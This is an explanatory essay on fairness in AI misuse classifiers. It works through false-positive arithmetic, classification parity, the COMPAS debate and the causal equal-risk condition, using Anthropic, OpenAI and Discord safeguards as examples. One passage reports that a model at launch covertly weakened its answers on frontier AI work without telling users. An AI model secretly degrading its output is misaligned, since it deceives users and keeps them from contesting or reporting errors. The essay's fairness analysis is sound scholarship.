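# Equal risk of false flags: applying causal equal protection to AI misuse classifiers

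## What misuse classifiers do and how their errors are counted

A misuse classifier is an automated check that scores how likely a request, a piece of content or an account is to break a usage rule. Companies that run AI services use these classifiers because the knowledge that helps a toxicologist can also help a poisoner, and because no staff could read every request. A flag is a positive decision by the classifier, whether the service then refuses the request, passes it to a weaker model, sends it to a human reviewer or bans the account.

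A classifier's mistakes may fall more often on some groups of users than on others. Causal equal protection is the principle that nobody should face a higher risk of wrongful classification because of a protected characteristic. A protected characteristic is a trait that law or morality singles out for protection, such as race, sex, religion or national origin. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi developed the principle for criminal trials and left open whether it holds outside the courtroom.

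### From request to flag

A typical misuse classifier is a machine-learning model, smaller than the model it guards, that developers train on examples of allowed and forbidden content. It gives each new request a score, say between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the request resembles the forbidden examples. The operator picks a threshold, and the service flags every request that scores at or above it. With a threshold of 0.8, a request that scores 0.83 is flagged and one that scores 0.79 goes through. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 catches more misuse but also flags more harmless requests. To reduce both kinds of mistake at once, developers need a classifier that better separates the scores of harmful and harmless requests.

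*Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a support article from Anthropic, describes the company's 2026 classifiers for its Claude models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The classifiers check every user request and everything the model reads with it, including stored memory, files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a flag. On Opus 5.5 they cover cybersecurity, biology, the development of frontier language models, and distillation, which here means attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. A distillation flag blocks the request outright. A flag in the other areas usually leads to a "fallback", in which the system reruns the request on a less capable model and tells the user. Anthropic distinguishes these classifier interventions from refusals by the model itself, which may decline a request for other policy reasons.

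When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon, that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months, and that harmful and beneficial work often look alike. For example, to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Anthropic therefore built in what it calls a safety margin, which means the classifier also blocks some requests that are very likely benign. These could include a user's request for help with a lab result.

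On 7 August Anthropic replaced that classifier. It rewrote the rules defining safeguarded and allowed content, spelled out benign uses, took comments from experts, produced new training data and retrained the system. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. The new classifier kept a smaller safety margin and still sent requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model.

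Misuse classifiers can use inputs other than text. Anthropic says its work on false positives includes "a range of account trust signals", but does not list them. A classifier that uses such signals may flag a message from one account and allow the same message from another.

### What a flag costs

A fallback is a mild penalty because the user still gets an answer, and Anthropic expects the weaker model to be helpful for most legitimate requests that Fable's classifiers stop. However, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and it may then fall back again because it still contains the original request. Anthropic also charges for requests that the biology, distillation and language-model classifiers stop before any output, explaining that its false positive rates are lowest in these categories.

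At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that users could not see. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the model deliberately weakened its answers without notice when it detected work on cutting-edge AI development. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and within a day of protests it decided to make the safeguard visible. Users who never learn of a flag cannot contest it or report it as a mistake.

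OpenAI's checks can affect more than a single request. *Cybersecurity checks* explains that OpenAI's automated safeguards monitor traffic to its most cyber-capable models, and that OpenAI may temporarily suspend access if suspicious activity passes set thresholds. If a business customer attaches an identifier to each end user, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, a false flag on one person may cause the whole organisation to lose access. OpenAI acknowledges that the system may occasionally flag legitimate security research. Customers who need access before the seven-day suspension ends have to contact support.

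A ban does more harm still, as happened on the chat platform Discord in 2026. Discord's safety system compares uploaded images with known harmful material. From May to early July, it wrongly matched harmless pictures of grids, such as chessboards and the item screens of the game Minecraft. The system was meant to pause uploads while a member of staff reviewed the match, but a bug made it ban the accounts instead and kept the bans from lifting automatically. In a statement quoted in Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*, Discord said the bug affected about 8,200 accounts, plus 200 more over one weekend. One user reported being permanently suspended for alleged child sexual abuse material after posting a Minecraft screenshot, according to Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*. Discord announced that it had reinstated everyone,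 but other users attached a note to the announcement disputing this.

In that case, the matching system produced false positives, as Discord expected, and the procedure that should have limited the harm to users failed. A classifier's error rate alone would not have shown how badly those users fared.

### Verification as a way around the filter

Users with a professional need can ask for looser checks. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work", because the skills needed to find and repair a weakness can also be used to exploit it. The programme offers vetted applicants three levels of access. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, and Specialized Access covers tests on critical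 infrastructure such as power grids.

The conditions are demanding and differ by type of applicant. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individuals to have a paid plan and a government-issued photo ID, and they may also have to take a live selfie. They can apply only for Defense Access. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access must have been a registered business for at least a year, and must show at least two testers with recognised certificates and evidence of recent work. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, and it reviews Specialized applications with the US government. Approved users may still find some permitted work blocked.

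A parallel Life Sciences Verification Program serves organisations that do biological research. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows how much difference these programmes make. Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, and Fable 5.2, which is on general sale, are the same underlying model. On one benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards were triggered. The average loss is small, but it falls entirely on the flagged tasks, and a researcher who does only such tasks would notice it every day.

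OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, which has a Blue tier and a more permissive Red tier that needs separate approval. Individuals must pass an identity check, have a paid plan and register a physical security key. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region and rejects anyone whose check shows they are under 18. If verification fails permanently, support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. The main remedy for people whom a classifier keeps wrongly flagging therefore depends on their documents, money, employer and place of residence.

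### Counting the errors

Windows Central compared Discord's wrongful bans with its more than 200 million monthly users, which gives a rate of about 4 in 100,000. That rate is a poor guide to the risk, because most of those users presumably never posted a picture of a grid. The rate may have been far higher among people who did. Much of the confusion about classifiers' error rates comes from dividing the number of errors by the size of the wrong group.

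Y is the true status of a request, with Y=1 if it breaches the rule and Y=0 if it does not. Four quantities then describe a classifier in use.

- The base rate is the share of all requests that breach the rule.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-breaching requests that the classifier flags.
- The false negative rate is the share of breaching requests that it fails to flag.
- Precision is the share of flagged requests that really breach the rule.

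Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests and 100 of them breach the rule, a base rate of 0.1%. Its classifier has a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10%. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaching (Y=1) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not breaching (Y=0) | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The classifier is right about 99% of the harmless requests and 90% of the harmful ones, and yet its precision is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. Eleven flags in twelve hit somebody who did nothing wrong. The reason is the size of the two groups: 1% of a very large number of innocent requests swamps 90% of a very small number of guilty ones. In general, with base rate *b*, false positive rate *f* and false negative rate *m*,

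precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

If misuse made up 5% of requests, the same classifier would have a precision of about 83%. At the base rate of 0.1%, its false positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.01%, for nine in ten flags to be correct.

Anthropic's August figure allows a rough estimate of a real classifier's precision. If the retrained version still caught everything the launch version had rightly caught, then the 85% of fallbacks that disappeared were all false positives, and the launch version's precision on biology was at most 15%. That assumption may not hold exactly, since Anthropic reports only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content. The estimate also counts every block on dual-use research as correct, which a legitimate virologist might dispute. It doesn't provide a false positive rate,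 because calculating one requires the number of harmless biology requests that users sent.

Low precision does not prove that a threshold is wrong. In the table, the classifier raises about eleven false flags for each breach it catches. That ratio looks easy to accept if a false flag means a somewhat weaker answer and a missed breach could help someone build a weapon. It looks much worse if each false flag means a lost account and an accusation of child abuse.

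Rates per request also don't show how false flags are distributed among users. These errors probably cluster. A classifier that wrongly flags a nurse's question about overdoses is likely to flag similar questions from the same nurse, while someone who only asks for recipes may never be flagged. At a false positive rate of 1%, users who each send 200 harmless requests would get an average of two false flags, but the nurse may get many more and the person asking for recipes may get none.

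### Observing a characteristic and setting it

Suppose members of one religion receive more false flags than other users. Researchers cannot tell from the count alone whether religion contributed to the difference, so they use causal graphs, diagrams in which each node represents a variable and each arrow represents a direct influence of one variable on another.

Take three nodes: A for religion (A=1 for members of a certain faith), C for country of residence, and F for the flag. Only harmless requests come into the example, so Y=0 throughout. The classifier treats accounts from one country with more suspicion, and most people in that country hold the faith in question. Country influences religion, because people tend to take up the religion around them, and country influences the flag. Religion itself has no effect on the flag. The graph is

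A ← C → F.

Half of the users live in the suspect country, where 80% hold the faith and the classifier flags 3% of harmless requests. The other half live elsewhere, where 20% hold the faith and the classifier flags 1% of harmless requests. If we observe that a user holds the faith (A=1), we can infer an 80% chance that they live in the suspect country. The risk of a flag on a harmless request is therefore 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 1% = 2.6% for these users, compared with 1.4% for users who don't hold the faith (A=0).

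Setting A=1 is a different operation, for which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(A=1). It gives the variable A the value 1 by intervention, deletes every arrow that points into A, and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. In this example, changing users' faith does not change where they live. Half of the users still live in each country, so the risk under do(A=1) is 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 1% = 2%, and under do(A=0) it is also 2%. The users in the suspect country may well have a complaint, but it concerns where they live. Causal equal protection compares the risks under do(A=1) and do(A=0), with true status held fixed.

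A different graph can produce the same counts. Let W stand for the presence of certain religious words in a request, and let the graph be

A → W → F.

Half of the users hold the faith. The words are used by 80% of them and 20% of other users, and the classifier flags 3% of harmless requests with the words and 1% of those without. The observed risks are again 2.6% and 1.4%. In this case, setting A=1 changes how people write, so the risk is 2.6% under do(A=1) and 1.4% under do(A=0), and religion accounts for the whole difference. An auditor who had only the flag rates for the two groups could not tell the two cases apart, even with more data of the same kind. The auditor would have to find out what the classifier responds to and why that differs between the groups.

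## Equal error rates across groups, and why they can mislead

Auditors who suspect a classifier of bias usually start by comparing its error rates between groups. Let C stand for the classifier's decision, with C=1 for a flag. (The example above used C for country.) Classification parity is the requirement that

P(C=1 | A=1, Y=0) = P(C=1 | A=0, Y=0)

and

P(C=1 | A=1, Y=1) = P(C=1 | A=0, Y=1).

The first equation requires harmless requests to have the same risk of a flag in every group, which makes the false positive rates equal. The second requires the same for harmful requests, which makes the false negative rates equal. Computer scientists also call this requirement "equalized odds". *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) classes it as a form of "separation", because the decision is statistically independent of the group once we know whether the request is harmful. Both equations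 compare users by the group an auditor observes, and neither contains a do-operator.

An auditor can check classification parity from a record of decisions and outcomes, without seeing inside a proprietary system. Parity is also morally appealing because people who behaved the same way get, on average, the same treatment. A cruder test compares the share of all requests flagged in each group. Even a perfect classifier would fail that test if one group broke the rule more often, but it would satisfy classification parity because it makes no errors in either group.

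The requirement became famous through COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not rearrested, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had scores that ProPublica counted as high risk, even though the score does not use race. Its makers replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that each score went with roughly the same chance of rearrest in both groups (Long 2020, *Fairness in machine learning*).

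### Unequal rates without unfair treatment

Several philosophers have described cases in which error rates differ between groups even though nobody seems to have treated anyone unfairly. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2024) retells one of these, from Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), as a story about trials. Each person has an objective chance of committing a crime, and an algorithm measures this chance perfectly and convicts anyone who scores above 0.5. There are two rooms of twenty people. In the first, ten people score 0.9 and ten score 0.1. In the second, ten score 0.6 and ten score 0.4.

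If outcomes match the chances, each room holds ten guilty and ten innocent people. In the first room, the algorithm convicts the ten people who score 0.9, and one of them is innocent. In the second, it convicts the ten who score 0.6, and four of them are innocent. The rates of false conviction are therefore 1/10 and 4/10, even though anyone who changed rooms would keep the same score and get the same verdict. The rates differ because the second room has more people close to the threshold, and even the best possible predictor will often be wrong about them.

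Hedden's original version uses coins. People in two rooms each hold a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, and the algorithm predicts heads whenever the label is above 0.5. With Hedden's numbers, the false positive rates in the two rooms are 3/10 and 4/10. Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria of fairness from the literature and finds that this algorithm can violate all of them except calibration at once, even though both rooms contain the same number of people whose coins land heads.

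In Long's case, a teacher grades two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, while Section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. Using the same rubric for both, the teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1 and 20 in Section 2, and 80% of the Bs in each section are correct. So 2 of the 20 A papers in Section 1 (10%) wrongly get a B, compared with 4 of the 10 in Section 2 (40%). Filbert, who wrote one of those four papers, complains that being in Section 2 made him four times as likely to wrongly get a B.

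Long thinks the complaint fails because Filbert has no reason to wish he were in the other section, where the teacher would have graded the same paper with the same rubric. Suppose the teacher had been a little harsher in Section 1 and had given 12 Bs, three of them wrongly. Filbert ought then to prefer Section 2, where the grading is gentler, even though the rate of false Bs in Section 1 would be 15%, still well below the 40% in Section 2.

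If the A papers in the two sections were alike, one rubric would misjudge the same share of them in each. In the example it misjudges 10% in Section 1 and 40% in Section 2, so the A papers in Section 2 must look more like B papers. In a classroom, that difference may be due to chance. But if one religious group's harmless requests look more like harmful ones than another group's do, an auditor would want to know why.

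Rooms and course sections also have no social importance, so Di Bello and colleagues add a case about religion, adapted from Beigang's *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (2023). A court system treats youth as evidence of guilt in violent crime, because young people commit more of it. Because of different patterns of migration and work, Christians tend to be younger than Muslims in one county and older in another. Innocent Christians are therefore convicted more often than innocent Muslims in the first county and less often in the second. If equal error rates were the test of fairness, the same system would be biased against Christians in one county and against Muslims in the other. The system may well be unfair to young people, but changing a defendant's religion would not change their age or the verdict.

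A content filter can produce the same pattern. In an invented example, a cybersecurity classifier flags 4% of harmless questions about network security and 0.5% of other harmless requests, and has no information about users' religion. In one city, network security accounts for 40% of harmless requests from Muslim users and 10% of those from Christian users, only because of where technology firms settled. The false positive rates are therefore 1.9% for Muslims and 0.85% for Christians. In a second city, the shares are reversed, so the rates are too. Network engineers could reasonably object to this filter, but their objection would not concern religion, which has no causal influence on the flags.

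### Equal rates that hide a bias

Parity can also hold when a decision-maker plainly discriminates. Di Bello and colleagues describe such a trial system, inspired by *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), by Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel. The jury convicts Black defendants more readily than white defendants on the same evidence, but prosecutors bring Black people to trial on weak evidence and white people only when the case is strong. Many of the Black defendants are therefore obviously innocent, and even this jury acquits them.

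The invented figures below show how the two biases can cancel out. The jury convicts white defendants only on strong evidence, but convicts Black defendants on moderate evidence too.

| Evidence | Innocent white | Innocent Black | Guilty white | Guilty Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 80 | 0 | 30 |
| Moderate | 80 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Strong | 20 | 5 | 70 | 40 |
| Convicted, out of 100 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 70 |

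Both conditions of classification parity hold exactly. Yet if the jury had held Black defendants to the standard it used for white ones, it would have convicted 5 innocent Black defendants instead of 20. It convicted the other 15 on evidence that would not have been enough to convict a white defendant.

Di Bello and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' theorem. The false conviction rate is the share of convicted defendants who are innocent, times the share of all defendants whom the jury convicts, divided by the share of all defendants who are innocent. If weak prosecutions raise the share of innocent defendants, and the jury's bias raises the share of convictions by the same factor, the rate stays the same. But this equalises only the false positive rates. Under the same assumptions, the jury would convict guilty Black defendants more often than guilty white ones, so the condition for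 Y=1 would fail. The table shows that a biased jury can satisfy both conditions.

User reports on a social platform could have the same effect as the prosecutors in this story. Imagine a classifier that judges only posts that somebody has reported. It flags 6% of harmless but borderline posts by Muslims and 3% of comparable posts by other people, and it never flags plainly harmless posts. Nobody reports plainly harmless posts by other people, but hostile users report so many by Muslims that they make up half of the harmless posts by Muslims that reach the classifier. This lowers the false positive rate for Muslims to 3%, the same as everyone else's, so the harassment makes the classifier look fair. An auditor who divided the false flags by all harmless posts, reported or not, would be more likely to notice the disparity.

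### Why equal error rates conflict with equal precision

Equal error rates also compete with another plausible demand, that a flag should be equally reliable whichever group it falls on. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova found the relation between the two while studying COMPAS. With *b* for the base rate, *v* for precision and *t* for the true positive rate (the share of breaching requests that the classifier catches, or one minus the false negative rate), the false positive rate *f* is

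*f* = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *t*.

This is the earlier formula for precision, solved for *f*. It follows from the definitions and holds for every classifier, however it works.

In a hypothetical example, two groups each send 100,000 requests, of which 1% are breaches in one group and 2% in the other. In both groups, the classifier catches 80% of breaches, and half of its flags are correct.

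| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Breaching requests | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Breaching requests flagged | 800 | 1,600 |
| Harmless requests | 99,000 | 98,000 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 800 | 1,600 |
| False positive rate | about 0.8% | about 1.6% |

Harmless members of the second group are twice as likely to be flagged, even though the classifier catches the same share of breaches in both groups and its flags are equally likely to be correct. To lower their false-flag rate to 0.8% while keeping precision at 50%, the operator could catch only about 40% of the second group's breaches. If the operator instead found a way to reach 0.8% while still catching 80%, precision in that group would rise to about 67%, and a flag would be more likely to be correct in the second group than in the first.

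Chouldechova proved that no classifier can give two groups equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and equal precision unless the groups have equal base rates or the classifier predicts perfectly. *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, by Erman, Furendal and Möller, likewise traces the conflict to imperfect prediction combined with unequal base rates. Misuse classifiers will usually meet both conditions.

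COMPAS fits the pattern. The police rearrested 51% of the Black defendants in Broward County and 39% of the white defendants. Combined with ProPublica's error rates, these base rates imply that about 63% of the Black defendants labelled high-risk were rearrested, compared with about 59% of the white defendants. The label was therefore about equally reliable for both groups, while the group with the higher rearrest rate also had the higher false positive rate. This does not show that the courts acted fairly. Long points out that rearrest is a poor measure of reoffending if the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, which makes the base rates themselves suspect.

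The burden on innocent members of the higher-rate group doesn't require anyone to know who belongs to it. Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, models a lender who scores applicants from financial data alone. In the model, an applicant whose true ability to repay is *a* can expect a score of

(1 − *γ*)*μ* + *γa*,

where *μ* is the average ability in the applicant's group and *γ*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the variation in ability that the data capture. The less the lender knows about individuals, the closer their scores lie to their group's average. Reich also tested this on US survey data, using assets, debts and income to predict whether people would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. Highly educated people had higher true and false positive rates than less educated people, although the model contained no information on education.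 A positive classification wins a borrower a loan. For someone whose requests go through a misuse classifier, it is a penalty, so the harmless members of the group with more breaches are the ones who lose.

Some philosophers have looked for ways around the conflict. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a criterion called Spanning, which is weaker than calibration and can hold alongside equal error rates in nontrivial cases. Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, removes the contradiction by modifying both demands with matching, a technique from causal inference that compares members of different groups who are alike in other relevant respects. Under either proposal, one group's harmless users in the table still receive twice as many false flags.

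### The case for keeping equal error rates

It is natural to find it unfair that harmless users in a group with a high base rate face a higher risk of false flags because of what other members do. In *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) support this reaction with the principle that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm. If only a real breach justifies a flag, then everyone who has committed no breach should have the same risk of being flagged, which is what the first parity equation requires.

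Long replies that parity gets its appeal from cases in which the decision-maker knows who deserves what. Suppose an organiser knows that 150 people are all short enough for a caving trip but has places for only 120. Fairness then requires a lottery in which men and women have the same one-in-five chance of missing out. A court or a classifier cannot identify who is innocent, so it can only weigh a possible false positive against a possible false negative in each case. Long says that if a defendant's score implies an 80% chance of rearrest, the risk of error is 20%, whatever the false positive rate of the defendant's group.

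Long's 20% is the chance that a person who scores at that level is innocent, while Loi and his co-authors care about the chance that an innocent person will be classified as guilty. Their measure better describes what an innocent person has to fear. But Filbert's case shows that a group's innocent members can be misclassified at a higher rate without this giving any of them a reason to wish they belonged to a different group.

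The legal scholar Deborah Hellman looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. A decision-maker who accepts many false positives to avoid a few false negatives is erring on the side of caution, and it would be unfair to do that with one group and the reverse with another. A filter may be doing this if it wrongly flags 2% of one group's harmless requests and misses 10% of its breaches, but wrongly flags 0.5% of another group's and misses 40%. The ratio can also mislead. In Hedden's rooms it is 3 in one and 1 in the other, although the algorithm uses the same threshold in both. Hellman allows for this by treating an unequal ratio as evidence of unfairness, not as unfairness in itself.

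Other defenders attack Hedden's example. Anders Søgaard, Klemens Kappel and Thor Grünbaum have criticised his proof, and Di Bello and colleagues cite them for the point that he assigns people to rooms at random. Random assignment gives both rooms the same expected mix of people, so the error rates would even out over many drawings. The gap belongs to one particular drawing, whereas differences between races or religions persist. But the gap also persists in each of Beigang's counties, where nobody assigned anything at random.

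Eleonora Viganò and three co-authors accept Hedden's proof but deny that it matters for most real predictions. They distinguish predictions based on one person's data from predictions based on data about many people, as one of the four explains in a summary, *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023). Hedden's coins fit the first type, because each coin's label describes only that coin. A misuse classifier fits the second, because it learns from requests that other people wrote, and a score of 0.8 reflects a resemblance to those requests. Hedden's perfectly informed algorithm is therefore a poor model for it. Still, the court in Beigang's example also relies on what other young people did, and its unequal error rates do not seem unfair to either religion. The distinction therefore limits what the coin example can prove, but it does not show that fairness requires equal error rates.

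Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen criticizes calibration, the criterion that Hedden and Long prefer. He argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that nobody thinks a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and that algorithms should not be held to a different standard. He is therefore open in principle to corrections that make false positive rates less unequal.

Unequal error rates are best treated as a warning sign. Hedden himself accepts that they may be some evidence of bias, and that the strength of this evidence depends on the base rates and on how many borderline cases each group contains. An auditor who finds that a filter wrongly flags one religion's requests twice as often should therefore check both. If neither explains the gap, miscalibration becomes a serious possibility. In one of Long's examples, white defendants with a risk score of 8 have an 80% chance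 of rearrest, but Black defendants with the same score have only a 60% chance. A court that detains everyone with that score wrongly detains 40% of the Black defendants who have it and 20% of the white ones, which Long agrees is unfair.

A high false positive rate can also be harmful when its cause is innocent. Long notes that wrongful detentions may hurt a community more as their number grows, and that outsiders may draw harmful conclusions about the group from the rate itself. Wrongful bans could have similar effects. A support forum that can survive losing one member may not survive losing a third of them, and an operator would then have reason to lower the rate even if the classifier had treated every member fairly.

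## The causal equal-risk condition

Error rates alone cannot settle whether group membership made anyone more likely to be wrongly flagged, so causal equal protection compares risks under intervention. Di Bello and colleagues developed this condition in stages, starting from a right that Di Bello had earlier claimed for innocent defendants.

### A right of innocent defendants

In 1992 the Minneapolis police arrested two Hmong brothers, Neng and Lee Vue, after a package of raw opium arrived at an apartment they rented. At their trial, an expert witness testified that 95% of the area's opium smuggling cases involved Hmong people. Since Hmong people made up 6% of the population, this implied that a Hmong resident was about 297 times as likely as anyone else to be trafficking. An appeals court reversed the convictions because the prosecution had invited the jury to weigh the brothers' ancestry.

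In *Profile Evidence, Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions*, Di Bello and O'Neil (2020) call this profile evidence, meaning a reliable correlation between having some property and committing some type of crime. In another of their examples, a person from a broken home who is unemployed and addicted to drugs is 200 times as likely to commit serious violence. If two suspects were otherwise equally likely to be guilty, this statistic would raise the probability of guilt to about 99.5% for the one who fits the profile. Because the statistic is informative, the objection to using it cannot be that it misleads a rational jury.

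Some scholars object that profile evidence weakens deterrence, because people who fit a profile face that evidence whether or not they commit the crime. Di Bello and O'Neil reply that the state owes deterrence to the public, so weakening it would not wrong the defendant. Other scholars object that profile evidence fails to treat defendants as individuals. But a jury can use a generalisation and still listen to evidence that this defendant is an exception.

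Di Bello and O'Neil appeal to equality before the law instead. They argue that innocent defendants have a right to "equal protection", by which they mean a right not to face a higher risk of mistaken conviction than other innocent defendants on comparably serious charges. They do not mean the clause of that name in the American constitution. If courts admitted profile evidence, innocent people who fit a profile would face a higher risk even if every juror weighed the statistics correctly.

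But ordinary evidence also produces unequal risks. Suppose an expert testifies that only a person with US shoe size 10 could have left the footprints at a crime scene. An innocent defendant who wears size 10 is then at greater risk of conviction than one who wears size 8, yet the testimony seems unobjectionable. Di Bello and O'Neil defended such trace evidence on the grounds that it could mistakenly incriminate anyone. They argued that although some people will match more traces than others, this does not make the risks of conviction unequal if jurors assess the evidence correctly. People with a common shoe size, for instance, match more footprints, but each match should count for less.

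Di Bello and his later co-authors nevertheless concluded that the right was too broad, because people with different bodies, temperaments or genes will always face different risks. They therefore limited the principle to socially salient traits, such as race, sex and class. The narrower principle does not support an objection to all profile evidence, which Di Bello and O'Neil had wanted. One of their cases was a gene variant that doubles the likelihood of violent behaviour. The narrower principle gives no reason to object to that evidence unless a socially salient trait influences who carries the variant.

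The restriction does not resolve the footprint example either. Men tend to have larger feet than women, so sex influences shoe size, which influences the verdict.

### Evidence before and after the act

The three authors distinguish the footprint from the statistic about the Hmong by where each falls in the causal order. Diagnostic evidence is produced by the act itself, as a footprint is. Predictive evidence concerns something that makes the act more or less likely beforehand, such as a violent childhood. For a misuse classifier, the text of a request for malware is diagnostic and the account's country is predictive.

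Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, in *Classification Parity, Causal Equal Protection and Algorithmic Fairness*, a workshop abstract from 2023, explain why the order matters. Let A be the protected characteristic, E the evidence, Y guilt and C the verdict. The graph for predictive evidence is

A → E → C, with a further arrow E → Y.

Suppose class (A) affects whether a child grows up around violence (E), and this exposure makes violent crime more likely. If the jury treats the exposure as incriminating, a poor background raises the risk of conviction (C) even for innocent people. Holding innocence fixed does not block the path from A through E to C.

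The graph for diagnostic evidence is

A → Y → E → C.

If men commit more burglaries than women and burglars leave fingerprints, then sex influences verdicts, but only because it influences who commits burglary. Innocent men and innocent women leave no prints at the scene, so they face the same risk of wrongful conviction. In the authors' terms, true status (here, guilt or innocence) mediates the whole influence of sex on the verdict.

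These two graphs suggest an interim principle, which Di Bello and colleagues call diagnostic fairness. Roughly, a decision treats people fairly if it rests on diagnostic rather than predictive evidence. The principle rules out the testimony about the Hmong and allows the fingerprint.

Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi have since criticized predictive evidence on other grounds. In *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026), they deny that a profile is evidence of the specific crime at all, although it may support a more generic hypothesis. Di Bello and O'Neil had taken the opposite view. The fairness argument doesn't depend on which view is right, since a profile that helps the jury can still put innocent people who fit it at greater risk.

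### Why diagnostic evidence is not enough

Diagnostic fairness fails because a protected characteristic can influence diagnostic evidence without influencing guilt. Eyewitness testimony is diagnostic, since witnesses report what the crime caused them to see. But in a segregated society, Black people may live closer to where crimes happen, so witnesses will see more Black people near crime scenes, including innocent people walking home.

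Suppose that 4% of innocent Black residents and 1% of innocent white residents pass near a scene around the time of the crime, and that witnesses wrongly identify one innocent passer-by in fifty. The risks of a false identification are 0.08% and 0.02%. (The numbers are invented.) The witnesses treat all passers-by alike and the court hears no profile evidence, but innocent Black residents still run four times the risk. With N for being near the scene, the graph contains two routes from race to verdict:

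A → Y → E → C and A → N → E → C.

Holding innocence fixed blocks the first route but not the second. Di Bello and colleagues therefore base the final form of causal equal protection on the total influence of a protected characteristic on the decision along all causal paths that do not pass through true status, rather than on the type of evidence the court used. This "unmediated influence" must not make the risk of error higher for one group than for another.

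The word "total" matters because one path may raise a group's risk while another lowers it. The principle doesn't require closing every unmediated path, and it can even call for the open use of race if that evens out the risks.

The authors use the same idea to answer the footprint case. Shoe size incriminates nobody until investigators find a print, so the actual evidence is a match between the print and the defendant. With S for shoe size and M for the match, they draw

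A → S → Y → M → C.

In this graph, Y stands for committing one particular crime, whose perpetrator turned out to wear size 10, so the arrow from S to Y does not mean that large feet make people criminal. Sex then influences the verdict only through Y, which the principle permits. They say the same about a witness's report of seeing a Black man at the scene.

This answer is open to doubt because shoe size affects the match even with innocence held fixed. An innocent defendant who wears size 10 shoes matches the print, but one who wears size 8 does not, so the graph seems to need another arrow from S to M. It may be better to follow Di Bello and O'Neil and assess the risk before the crime, when the print could still be any size. Even then, if men leave most of the prints, innocent men will match more often than innocent women, and courts would have to give such matches less weight to keep the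 risks equal. Misuse classifiers have the same problem when one group's harmless requests happen to resemble harmful ones.

### What the two interventions remove

For false positives, let R(*a*) be the risk of a wrongful decision when we set membership to *a* and true status to innocent:

R(*a*) = P(C=1 | do[A=*a*], do[Y=0]).

The condition is then

R(1) = R(0).

Here C=1 can be a conviction or a flag. A parallel equation with Y=1 covers false negatives.

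The term do[A=1] removes any association that comes only from a shared cause of membership and the evidence, as in the earlier example of religion and country of residence. It keeps the effects of membership, including indirect ones such as the effect of race on where people live.

The intervention do[Y=0] makes everyone innocent, or every request harmless, and deletes the arrows that point into Y. Group membership can then no longer affect the decision by making breaches more or less common.

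The second intervention also differs from looking only at the cases that happen to be harmless. Suppose half of a group's members and half of all other users connect through an anonymising network, and a filter flags everyone who does. Membership has no influence on who uses the network. Half of the members on the network break the rule, and no one else does. Out of 100 members, 50 use the network and 25 of these are guilty, which leaves 25 network users among the 75 innocent members. The false positive rate is therefore 33% for members and 50% for others.

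The filter does not favour members. Their rate is lower only because removing the guilty members also removed many network users. This is collider bias, which arises when we select cases by a variable, here Y, that two other variables both influence. Under do[Y=0] everyone stays in the comparison, and the risk is 50% whether we set A to 1 or to 0, so the filter is equally harsh on both groups. It may still be far too harsh on people who use the network.

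### One observed gap, two verdicts

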